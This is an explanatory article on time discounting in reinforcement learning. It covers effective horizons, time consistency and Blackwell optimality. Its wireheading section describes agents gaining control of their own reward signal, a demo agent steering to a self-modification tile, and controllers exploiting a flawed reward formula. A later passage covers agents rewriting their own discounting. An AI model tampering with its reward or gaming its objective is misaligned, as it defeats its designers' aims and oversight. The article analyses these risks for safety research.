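# Time discounting in reinforcement learning: does it make agents favour near-term reward, and does it prevent wireheading?

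## How a discount factor sets an agent's horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Nobody shows it the right action, so it adjusts its behaviour using the rewards it receives. The mathematics grew out of operations research and dynamic programming in the 1950s, and engineers now use it to control robots, play games and train language models. Most of these systems use time discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A single number, the discount factor, usually sets how steeply the reward's weight falls. Discounting has also entered debates about AI safety, because an agent that gives little weight to the distant future might seem unlikely to undertake long schemes for getting reward, including taking control of the reward itself.

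### Reward, return and value

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the basic terms with a robot in a room that has a charging station. The robot is the agent and the room is its environment. The robot's state is the square of floor it stands on. At each step it takes an action, which is to move up, down, left or right, and receives a reward: +10 for reaching the charger, −5 for hitting a wall, or −1 for any ordinary step. Reaching the charger ends the episode. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick a move in each square. If something else affects what happens next, such as the battery level, the state has to include that too.

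Suppose the charger is three moves away. The shortest route brings −1, −1 and +10. The return is the sum of these rewards, each with a weight that shrinks with delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. The route has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 with γ = 0.9, but only 1 with γ = 0.5.

If the robot has a fifth action, standing still, with a reward of 0, the discount factor determines whether it moves at all. Walking to a charger three squares away beats standing still only if 10γ² is more than 1 + γ, which requires a γ above about 0.37. At γ = 0.2, the robot will walk to a charger two squares away but not to one three squares away.

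The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there onwards under a given policy, averaged over the possible outcomes of its moves. In a noisy version of Bista's room, for example, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each. The Bellman equation relates values recursively, with the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Without slips and with γ = 0.9, the last square before the charger has a value of 10, the one before it −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the third −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, the same figure as before. A robot that has learned these values can take long-run reward into account by looking only one step ahead.

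At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and considers only the reward for the present step. Knox and Stone explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this makes learning much simpler, because the problem reduces to supervised learning, the task of predicting a known answer. They also note that the trainer must then use reward to specify the policy move by move, and can't just set a goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it. At γ = 1, the trainer can set just the goal by giving a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal, and the agent may find a better route than the trainer knew.

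*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that γ can be set to 1 in a task with a definite end. In a task that never ends, the undiscounted sum can grow without limit. If γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds M, the return cannot exceed M/(1−γ).

### From discount factor to horizon

The factor 1/(1−γ) in that bound is also the usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks, called its effective horizon. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Without discounting, it would reach the same total after 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (Holme, Rabault and colleagues, 2026) gives 1/(1−γ) as a common rule of thumb for how much of the future an agent takes into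 account.

The effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps also arises in other ways. *Why wait?* (2026), a comparison of waiting problems across biology, economics and machine learning, treats γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step, so the effective horizon is the average number of steps the agent gets. The paper also solves a small problem in which an agent lives off a growing stock and its reward is the logarithm of what it consumes. The best policy is to consume a fraction 1−γ of the stock at each step, whatever the growth rate. At γ = 0.99 that is one per cent, roughly what someone would take to make a fixed stock last a hundred steps.

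*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a third derivation. It starts with an agent that is d steps from a goal and can coarsen its clock by a factor k, so that the goal counts as only d/k steps away. The best k is the one at which getting slightly closer changes value the most. If k is too small, the goal is so many steps away that discounting flattens the difference, and if k is too large, a little progress is such a small part of a coarse step that it barely changes value. When γ is close to 1, the best k puts the goal about 1/(1−γ) coarse steps away. This gives the effective horizon a basis beyond convention, since it is the distance at which progress toward the goal is easiest for this learner to detect.

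Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and the steps after the hundredth hold 37 per cent of the total weight. A large enough reward there can outweigh all the nearer ones.

The half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half, is easier to picture. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon for γ near 1. Theorists often want a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the smallest number of steps that includes all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. For a fixed γ, this is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes that if returns are scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that ignores everything past this horizon misjudges its return by at most ε.

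| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 44 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 459 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 4,603 | 0.90 |

The closer the discount factor γ is to 1, the more a small increase lengthens the agent's effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 adds about one step, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900.

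Geometric discounting, which weights steps by powers of a fixed γ, is the common choice, and it keeps the horizon the same for the agent's whole life. Leike's definition admits any non-negative weights with a finite sum. A designer can weight all steps equally up to a deadline and give later ones no weight, which makes the horizon shrink as the deadline approaches. If step t instead has weight 1/t², the horizon grows with the agent's age. At step t, half the remaining weight lies within roughly the next t steps, so an agent a thousand steps old looks about a thousand steps ahead.

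### Why γ means nothing without the step length

All these horizons are in steps, and a step can last any amount of time. In continuous time the return becomes an integral,

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) r(t) dt,

where r(t) is the rate at which reward flows at time t and ρ (rho) is the discount rate per unit of time. Cut time into steps of length Δ. Each step multiplies the weight by e^(−ρΔ), so

γ = e^(−ρΔ), or equally ρ = −ln γ / Δ.

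*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robot arms, links the discrete and continuous forms in this way. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) does too, and also converts a reward of R per step into a rate of R/Δ per unit of time. Without this conversion, halving the step while giving the same reward at each one would double the reward per unit of time.

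In continuous time with discount rate ρ, the effective horizon is 1/ρ and the half-life is ln 2 / ρ, both in units of time such as seconds or days. Measured in steps, 1/ρ equals −1/ln γ, which is close to 1/(1−γ) when γ is near 1. The relative gap between the two grows as γ falls, from 9.5 versus 10 steps at γ = 0.9 to 1.4 versus 2 at γ = 0.5.

γ can mislead if the length of a time step is ignored. Knox and Stone reviewed earlier systems that learned from rewards given by human trainers and found that nearly all of them discounted steeply. One system, with γ = 0.99, seemed to be an exception, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, or 200 steps a second. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the half-life was about a third of a second. In an agent that acts once a day, the same γ gives a half-life of about ten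 weeks.

An engineer who shortens that controller's sample interval from 5 milliseconds to 2.5 but leaves γ at 0.99 halves its horizon in seconds. To keep the same horizon, the engineer has to raise γ to the square root of 0.99, about 0.995. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* rightly treats the discount factor as part of the objective and separate from the sample interval. Changing the interval while holding γ fixed changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

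Holme and colleagues trained controllers to adjust fuel injection in a simulated rotating detonation engine, a combustion engine in which detonation waves run around a ring-shaped chamber. The time between actions, Δ, varied from 0.25 to 8 units across their set-ups. They fixed the physical horizon T at 10 units and set γ = 1 − Δ/T, which gives 0.975 for the fastest controller and 0.2 for the slowest. By the 1/(1−γ) measure, both look 10 units ahead, although 0.2 on its own would suggest a nearly myopic agent. Training went better with this rule than with one fixed γ. The rule is a straight-line approximation to e^(−Δ/T) and is rough for long steps. At 8 units, the exponential would give 0.45 instead of 0.2.

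The notation can also cause minor confusion. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) writes the continuous weight as e^(−γt), so its γ is a rate rather than a discount factor, and a large γ means a short horizon.

### Wireheading and reward hacking

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can influence its reward only by doing better or worse at the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the standard theory also assumes this, placing the reward mechanism outside the environment in which the agent acts. The assumption fails for a general-purpose AI, because the computer that stores the reward values is part of the world the AI can affect.

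If that computer is in the robot's room, the robot can either go and charge or roll over to the computer and make it record +10 at every step from then on. The second option is wireheading, which means gaining control of the process that produces one's own reward. Many authors call it reward tampering. The term "wireheading" alludes to a wire that stimulates the pleasure centre of a brain, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly compares it to drugs that raise pleasure directly. Everitt and Hutter, quoted in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), described reinforcement-learning agents as "incentivised to shortcut the reward sensor for maximum reward".

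Reward hacking is a wider class that covers any way of getting high reward that the designer did not want, and much of it involves no tampering. For example, Holme and colleagues meant to reward the detonation-engine controllers for steady, evenly spaced waves. Under early versions of their formula, some policies produced a pattern that looked regular at the end of each action but was irregular in between. Flat, high-pressure states also scored well on the terms for steadiness and symmetry, though a flat state contains no detonation waves. The formula itself was wrong, and no controller touched the code that computed its reward.

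*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a measure that works as designed but captures the designer's aim badly, from wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement. The two need different remedies. Holme and colleagues repaired their reward by judging stability over the whole action and penalising flat states, but a better formula does not stop an agent that can overwrite the result. To prevent wireheading, the designer needs a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

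Papers use the term "wireheading" differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves it for rewriting the source code of the reward function. It lists two other kinds of reward tampering: influencing the people whose judgements train a learned reward model, and manipulating the inputs to the reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reviews reward hacking and wireheading as separate lines of research, whereas other papers treat one as a subclass of the other. The broad sense of wireheading is more useful for a question about discounting. Whether the agent targets the code, the sensor or the stored number, it may have to spend some steps now to gain control of its reward later, and the discount factor determines how much that later reward counts in its decision.

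*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) includes a small demonstration of how an agent's horizon affects wireheading. An agent that plans six steps ahead explores a grid in search of a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives carries maximal reward. The agent searches normally until the self-modification tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. After that it does nothing useful, since every action gives the maximum reward. The six steps were a hard limit on the planner's search, whereas a discount factor only reduces the weight of later rewards. The demonstration gives some reason to hope that a short horizon protects against wireheading, but also some reason to doubt it, because the protection lasted only until the agent came within six steps of the tile.

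The remaining questions are whether discounting makes an agent favour early reward over late reward, and whether it prevents wireheading or only affects when wireheading is worthwhile for the agent.

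## The view that discounting is a preference for early reward

On the most direct reading, the discount factor is part of an agent's preferences. Two agents with the same reward function, knowledge and options can still act differently because one gives later reward less weight. A low γ is then like impatience in a person. It may be an odd preference, but an agent makes no mistake by acting on it.

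### Samuelson's discounted utility

The formula comes from economics. Paul Samuelson set it out in 1937, in a short article on how to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income or goods. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that choice over time was only a means to that end. Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spreads the spending over a period, and tried to work back from the pattern of spending to the person's utility function. This required an assumption about what the person maximises:

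J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

Here x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the satisfaction it brings, b is the end of the period, and π is the constant rate at which the person discounts future satisfaction. If reward replaces U(x) and the period has no end, the formula becomes the continuous-time return of reinforcement learning.

In Samuelson's model, U describes what a person enjoys and π describes how much they mind waiting for it. Two people could have the same U but different π. On the preference view, the same distinction applies to artificial agents.

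Samuelson had doubts about the model and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such an integral. It also leaves out any interaction between one moment and another. Fievet gives the example of a diner who values the first dish differently depending on whether a second will follow. These doubts matter less for a machine. A designer can record earlier events in the state, so that reward depends on them, and can program a planner to maximise a discounted sum whether or not people do. (Whether a trained agent takes on the time preference of its training is a separate matter.)

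### A smaller reward sooner or a larger one later

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start, the first option is worth 100γ³ and the second 110γ⁴, so the agent waits if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.909. With the paper's γ of 0.75, the options are worth 42.2 and 34.8, and the agent takes the 100. With a γ of 0.95, they are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it waits.

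An agent with γ = 0.9 also takes the 100, although its effective horizon is ten steps and both rewards lie well inside it. The agent can take the 110 fully into account and still turn it down, because one step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, which slightly outweighs the extra 10. This is good evidence that discounting is a preference for early reward rather than an inability to consider later ones.

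A higher γ doesn't always move an agent from the early option to the late one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch's return is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
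| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | left |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | left |

The preference switches where 50γ − 50γ² equals 10, at γ values of about 0.276 and 0.724. When γ is low, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat an immediate 10. When γ is middling, the 50 keeps a fair amount of its value, and the loss one step later is discounted noticeably more. As γ approaches 1, the gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the immediate 10 is preferred again.

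So a preference for early reward is also a preference for late penalties. An agent with γ = 0.5 takes a branch whose rewards sum to zero, because the gain comes one step before the loss. The most patient and the least patient agents both go left, so an observer who sees an agent go left learns little about its γ. When the choice is between one early reward and one larger late reward, it changes only once as γ increases. In a second fork from Samiei and colleagues, the options are 10 immediately and a later reward worth 200γ⁴, and the choice changes at about γ = 0.47. In any finite problem, the choice stops changing above some value of γ, called the Blackwell threshold, which is 0.724 in the first fork.

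### What rational preferences require

An agent that lives forever needs some preference for early reward to get anything done. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives the example of a reward that an agent can collect only once, at any step k, and that is worth (k−1)/k. An agent with a known last step should wait until then, but one with no last step and no discounting can always get slightly more by waiting another step, so it never collects. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it collects at step 4 and gets 3/4.

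This shows that some discounting can be useful, but not that a rational agent must discount. Economists have tried to prove that it must since Tjalling Koopmans derived discounted utility from axioms in 1960. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) adapts his approach to agents that act under uncertainty. The agent ranks prospects, each a state together with a policy to follow from there, and its ranking has to satisfy seven axioms.

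The first four axioms are standard in the theory of choice under risk. They require that an agent that prefers A to B doesn't also prefer B to A, that its preferences form a consistent ranking, that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't reverse their order, and that no prospect is infinitely better or worse than another. Together they imply that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. The fifth axiom makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it will never meet.

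The sixth axiom, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its future plans the same way just before an action and just after it. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that if the agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of following the first plan forever as n grows. Pitis calls this a mild form of impatience, since it keeps the infinitely distant future from outweighing everything nearer.

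From these axioms Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here s is the current state, a the action, Π the policy the agent follows afterwards and s′ the next state. The derivation uses the fact that utility scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit. Dynamic consistency requires utilities before and after the action to rank plans the same way, so one scale must be a linear conversion of the other. The constant in that conversion is the reward R, and the multiplier is the discount factor Γ. Discounting therefore follows from consistent preferences and doesn't have to be added for convenience.

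But this Γ can change with the state and the action. Agents with an ordinary fixed γ satisfy all seven axioms, but so do many other agents. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever has utility 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping immediately has utility 80, and waiting one step before jumping has utility 70. From the high path, making two immediate jumps has utility 70, and waiting one step before making them has utility 60.

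No fixed γ fits these numbers. If taking one step on the middle path before a prospect worth 80 is worth 70 in total, the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ, and staying on that path forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). The same reasoning gives (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ) for the high path. For any γ, staying on the high path is then worth 10 less than staying on the middle one, when it should be worth 50 more. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* fits all the utilities with discount factors of 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 on the middle one and 0.9 on the low one.

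The discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps. If the agent has a 50% chance of falling off the high path at each step, a factor of 1.5 on that path averages 0.75 per step, and expected utility stays finite. While it remains on the path, the agent gives later reward more weight than earlier reward. The axioms therefore support discounting in the long run, but not a preference for early reward at every step. Research on variable factors continues. *AdaGamma* (2026), for example, concerns discounting that depends on the state.

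Another of Pitis's results complicates the claim that γ is part of the agent's preferences. For any agent that satisfies the axioms and any fixed γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal. The reward is the utility of an action minus γ times the expected utility of the next state. Even γ = 0 works, if the designer makes each action's immediate reward equal to its whole long-run utility. A myopic agent could then behave exactly like a far-sighted one. The two agents may still rank inferior policies differently, which matters if an agent never finds the best one.

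Fievet describes a similar result in economics, which Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Many different pairs of discount rate and utility function can fit the same choices over time, so the rate alone doesn't measure preference for the present. The preference view is most defensible as a claim about reward and discounting together. If the reward function stays fixed, changing γ changes the agent's objective. But someone who knows γ and not the reward function can predict very little about how the agent will behave.

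### Impatience or risk of death

The same arithmetic can describe an agent with no impatience. Suppose an agent gives reward equal weight whenever it arrives, but has a probability of 1−γ of dying at each step, after which it collects nothing. It survives to collect a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so the reward's expected value is γᵗ times its size. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this agent and an ordinary discounter assign the same value to every action under every policy.

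The match holds only if the agent can't change the risk. If nothing can kill it inside a shelter, an agent at risk has a strong reason to go there, while a merely impatient agent has none. An agent that learns it has overestimated the danger should also become more patient, whereas an impatient agent that is certain to survive until step 4 may still take the 100 at step 3. On the survival reading, γ is a belief about the chance of surviving each step, so it can be wrong. If a robot's run doesn't have a 0.01 chance of ending at each step, a γ of 0.99 expresses either impatience or some other purpose of the designer.

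An agent that is unsure of the risk should use a different discount curve. Fedus and colleagues build on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, who treated the death rate as unknown. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1+kt). Discounting by this chance is called hyperbolic discounting. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because an agent that has survived a long time probably faces a low death rate. Many experiments have found similar curves in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons.

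Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a small environment where the agent picks one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, and the risk of death changes from episode to episode. Hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best fixed γ. When the team drew the risks from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 and 0.266 respectively, so most of the advantage came from the agent correctly assuming how the risk varied.

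### Tasks that outrun the horizon

A fixed γ gives a fixed effective horizon, whether γ represents a preference or a belief. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. The horizon can also be too short in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine can mean giving up reward now for information that helps only later, so for any γ below 1, even an agent that plans perfectly can settle permanently on an inferior machine.

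This agent acted correctly by its own discounted objective, so a designer who is unhappy with the result must have wanted something other than what γ expressed. There was a similar mismatch when Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards in two clusters on a grid. They scored the agents on the total number of rewards collected, which is not what an agent with γ below 1 maximises. An effective horizon of 16 steps worked best when the clusters were tight, and 32 steps worked best when they were spread out.

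A designer might try raising γ while the agent runs. Hutter notes that this would make the agent inconsistent, because it would start to abandon its own plans.

### Which agents keep to their plans

A time-consistent agent keeps preferring the plan it made earlier. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far in the future it is, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Samuelson had already noticed that the person in his 1937 model would make the same spending decisions if they made a new plan at every moment.

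Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a more general test. An agent is time-consistent if and only if its later weights are its original weights multiplied by a constant, since a common multiplier leaves every comparison unchanged. If weights depend only on delay, then after one step each remaining reward takes the weight for a delay one step shorter. To pass the test, all the weights must grow by the same factor, so each must be a fixed fraction γ of the one before, which makes them powers of γ. In the earlier example, the agent compares 100γ³ with 110γ⁴ at the start and 100 with 110γ at step 3, and gets the same answer both times.

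Hyperbolic discounting fails the test. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose the $100 once the 30 days have passed. An agent does the same if it gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2d):

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | wait |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | wait |
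| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 1 | 83.3 | 78.6 | take the $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | take the $100 |

This happens only if the two rewards are fairly close in size. If the later one were $130, the agent would prefer to wait on each of those days.

The survival reading can produce a hyperbolic curve without the reversal. An agent that has survived 30 days should lower its estimate of the danger, because its survival is evidence that its world is probably safe. Its chance of surviving one more day is then (1 + 30k)/(1 + 31k), the same ratio it used when it made the plan. The reversal occurs only if the agent restarts the curve each morning as if it had learned nothing.

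A γ that changes with time also causes reversals. In Gan and colleagues' version of the choice between 100 and 110, the agent has γ = 0.95 at step 0 and plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its γ drops to 0.75, which makes the 100 worth 56.3 and the 110 worth 46.4, so it switches to the 100. Pitis's factors also vary, but they don't cause reversals because they depend on the state and action, so the agent applies the same ones whenever it evaluates a given route.

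A planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can do even worse. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that counts only rewards from the current step and the next, and can collect a single reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 as the agent waits. At each step, the agent plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, reproduced this kind of behaviour in a simulation. At every step their agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. They gave it full knowledge of the environment and ran it for 200 steps.

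With exponential discounting and a γ of 0.4 or less, the agent kept taking the rewards of 4 and earned 792 in total. At 0.6 or more, it followed the long route and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it wavered between the two, which the team attributed to errors in its approximate search. It did not depart from its previous plan at any γ.

The team also tried eleven hyperbolic curves, and ten of them produced consistent behaviour. With the other one, the agent planned at every step to take one more 4 and then set out for the 1,000. It took the 4 all 200 times and never set out. So inconsistent discounting doesn't always produce inconsistent behaviour, but a bad combination of curve and task can make the agent miss out on a lot of reward.

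Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting, the family that includes the 1/t² weights mentioned earlier. The agent took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated between them and the long route, and finally settled on the long route. It earned a total reward of 15,412 and never deviated from its plans. Hutter recommends this kind of discounting because it lets an agent become more far-sighted while remaining consistent. The designer doesn't have to choose one horizon in advance, though the agent acts short-sightedly at first.

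### Would an agent change its own discount rate?

An agent that discounts exponentially has no reason to change its γ, even if it can, because it judges the change by the γ it has now. If it leaves γ alone, its later choices will be the ones it currently considers best, and a different γ could at most lead to equally good ones. For example, the agent with γ = 0.75 plans to take 100 at step 3. If it switched to 0.95, it would wait for the 110, which it currently values at 34.8, compared with 42.2 for the 100. It would therefore refuse the switch. An agent with γ = 0.95 has the same kind of reason to refuse a switch to 0.75.

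This argument covers only reasons that come from the discounting itself. An immediate reward of 8 for switching would be enough to make the agent with γ = 0.75 switch, because it loses only 7.4 by doing so. If γ is an estimate of the chance of survival, evidence about the danger should change it. The argument also assumes that the agent plans with its γ and can predict what it will do later.

A hyperbolic agent that foresees its own reversal does have a reason to change. In the example with the $100 and the $110, it values waiting for the $110 at 15.3 today but expects to take the $100, which it values at 14.3. It would pay up to about 99 cents today to commit itself to waiting. Lattimore and Hutter show that it could fix the problem by keeping the weight it now gives each date, even as that date approaches.

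The frozen weights would make the agent more patient as time passed. At the start, a day's delay cuts the value of an immediate reward by 17 per cent. A year later, the same delay would cut it by only about 0.3 per cent. A designer who chose a steep hyperbolic curve to keep an agent focused on the near term could end up with a far-sighted one if the agent could modify itself.

An agent that can't bind itself can still plan around its future behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter treat each later step as a separate player with its own weights and look for a policy from which no player would gain by departing. Such a policy always exists, but there can be several, with different rewards. Gan and colleagues prove that finding one is EXPTIME-hard when γ changes, meaning that the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas a fixed γ allows a solution in polynomial time.

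An agent has little incentive to modify itself if the inconsistency is small. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from broken plans is limited by how much the agent's weights change from step to step. An exponential discounter with rounding errors, for example, would therefore gain almost nothing by rewriting itself.

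## The view that discounting is a computing device

Many designers who set γ to 0.99 have no preference for early reward. They want a program that does well over a whole game or a whole year, and they discount because the algorithms work better that way. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, give the example of Atari video games, a common test for learning agents, where researchers usually train agents with γ below 1 but score them on the undiscounted total (γ = 1). Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, mention applications in which γ serves only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates. On this view, γ is a technical setting, and a designer would raise it towards 1 if doing so had no drawbacks.

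### Finite sums and shrinking errors

Discounting keeps every return finite, at most r_max/(1−γ) when the largest reward per step is r_max, so it can rank agents that an undiscounted sum can't. An agent that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite undiscounted return, but at γ = 0.99 their returns are 100 and 200.

Discounting also makes values easier to compute. Value iteration, a standard method for an agent that has a model of its environment, starts with a guess at the value of every state and updates the guesses in repeated sweeps. Each sweep replaces every guess with the best available total of immediate reward plus γ times the current guess for the next state. The immediate reward is exact, so the only error comes from the guess for the next state, and the sweep multiplies that error by γ. If γ = 0.9 and every initial guess is within 50 of the true value,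 every estimate is within 45 after one sweep and within 40.5 after two. Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same final values whatever the initial guesses were.

Cutting the initial error to 1 per cent takes n sweeps, where γⁿ = 0.01. That is about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999. These figures match the number of steps that hold 99 per cent of the discount weight because the same equation gives both. At γ = 1, the error is not guaranteed to shrink. For example, if a single state gives a reward of 1 at every step, each sweep adds 1 to its estimated value, so the estimate never settles.

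Other methods slow down too. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known limits. Strategy iteration, which improves a whole policy at a time, needs a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). For some methods that learn without a model, the work required grows as the cube of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the number of rounds by about 10 and the work for those model-free methods by about 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and an easy problem may need far less.

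### When a higher γ stops changing behaviour

A designer who cares about long-run reward can still use a γ below 1, as long as it leads to the policy that maximizes that reward. Suppose an agent chooses once between path A, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and path B, which gives nothing for ten steps and then 2 at every step. The return is 1/(1−γ) for path A and 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ) for path B, so B has the higher return when γ¹⁰ is more than ½, which requires a γ above about 0.933.

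| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Return of A | Return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | A |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 23.9 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 180.9 | B |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 19,980 | B |

The agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.9999 act alike, although the second has an effective horizon 500 times as long. Both get the highest possible long-run average reward, 2 per step.

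For these payoffs, the agent takes path B if its half-life is longer than the ten-step wait. With a wait of 100 steps, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9931, and with 1,000 steps, above 0.9993. The arithmetic is the same if the agent spends the wait seizing control of its reward signal.

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Researchers now call such a policy Blackwell-optimal.

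Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are linear, with one equation per state, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many points. For paths A and B, the difference is (2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1 − γ), which is zero only at γ ≈ 0.933. A finite problem has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there is some value of γ below 1 beyond which their ranking no longer changes and the best policy stays the same.

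Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1, but a program that solves the problem at one high γ might return a different policy that ties for best only at that γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out this possibility, which earlier work had often overlooked. They therefore define the Blackwell threshold as the value of γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and prove that every finite problem has one.

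When γ is above the threshold, an agent that plans perfectly acts the same way whatever the exact value of γ, so its discounting doesn't express any preference that an observer could detect. This is the strongest argument for treating γ as a computing device. Below the threshold, discounting affects the agent's choices, and a designer who wants long-run reward gets the wrong policy.

The theorem covers only finite problems. Hutter's example, in which a single reward grows while the agent waits, has no threshold because a large enough increase in γ always makes the agent wait longer.

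### How close to 1 the threshold can be

The sharpest known bounds on the threshold date from October 2026. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a problem by its number of states n, the size W of its largest reward, and a number M such that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Rewards are whole numbers. If γ is the Blackwell threshold, then

γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding the half down. The left side is the effective horizon minus one step.

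For ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities in tenths, the right side is about 1.8 trillion. An earlier bound by three of the same researchers gives about 9 × 10²⁸ for this case. The new figure is much smaller but still of little practical use, because a designer who relied on it would need over 8 trillion sweeps of value iteration to cut the error to 1 per cent.

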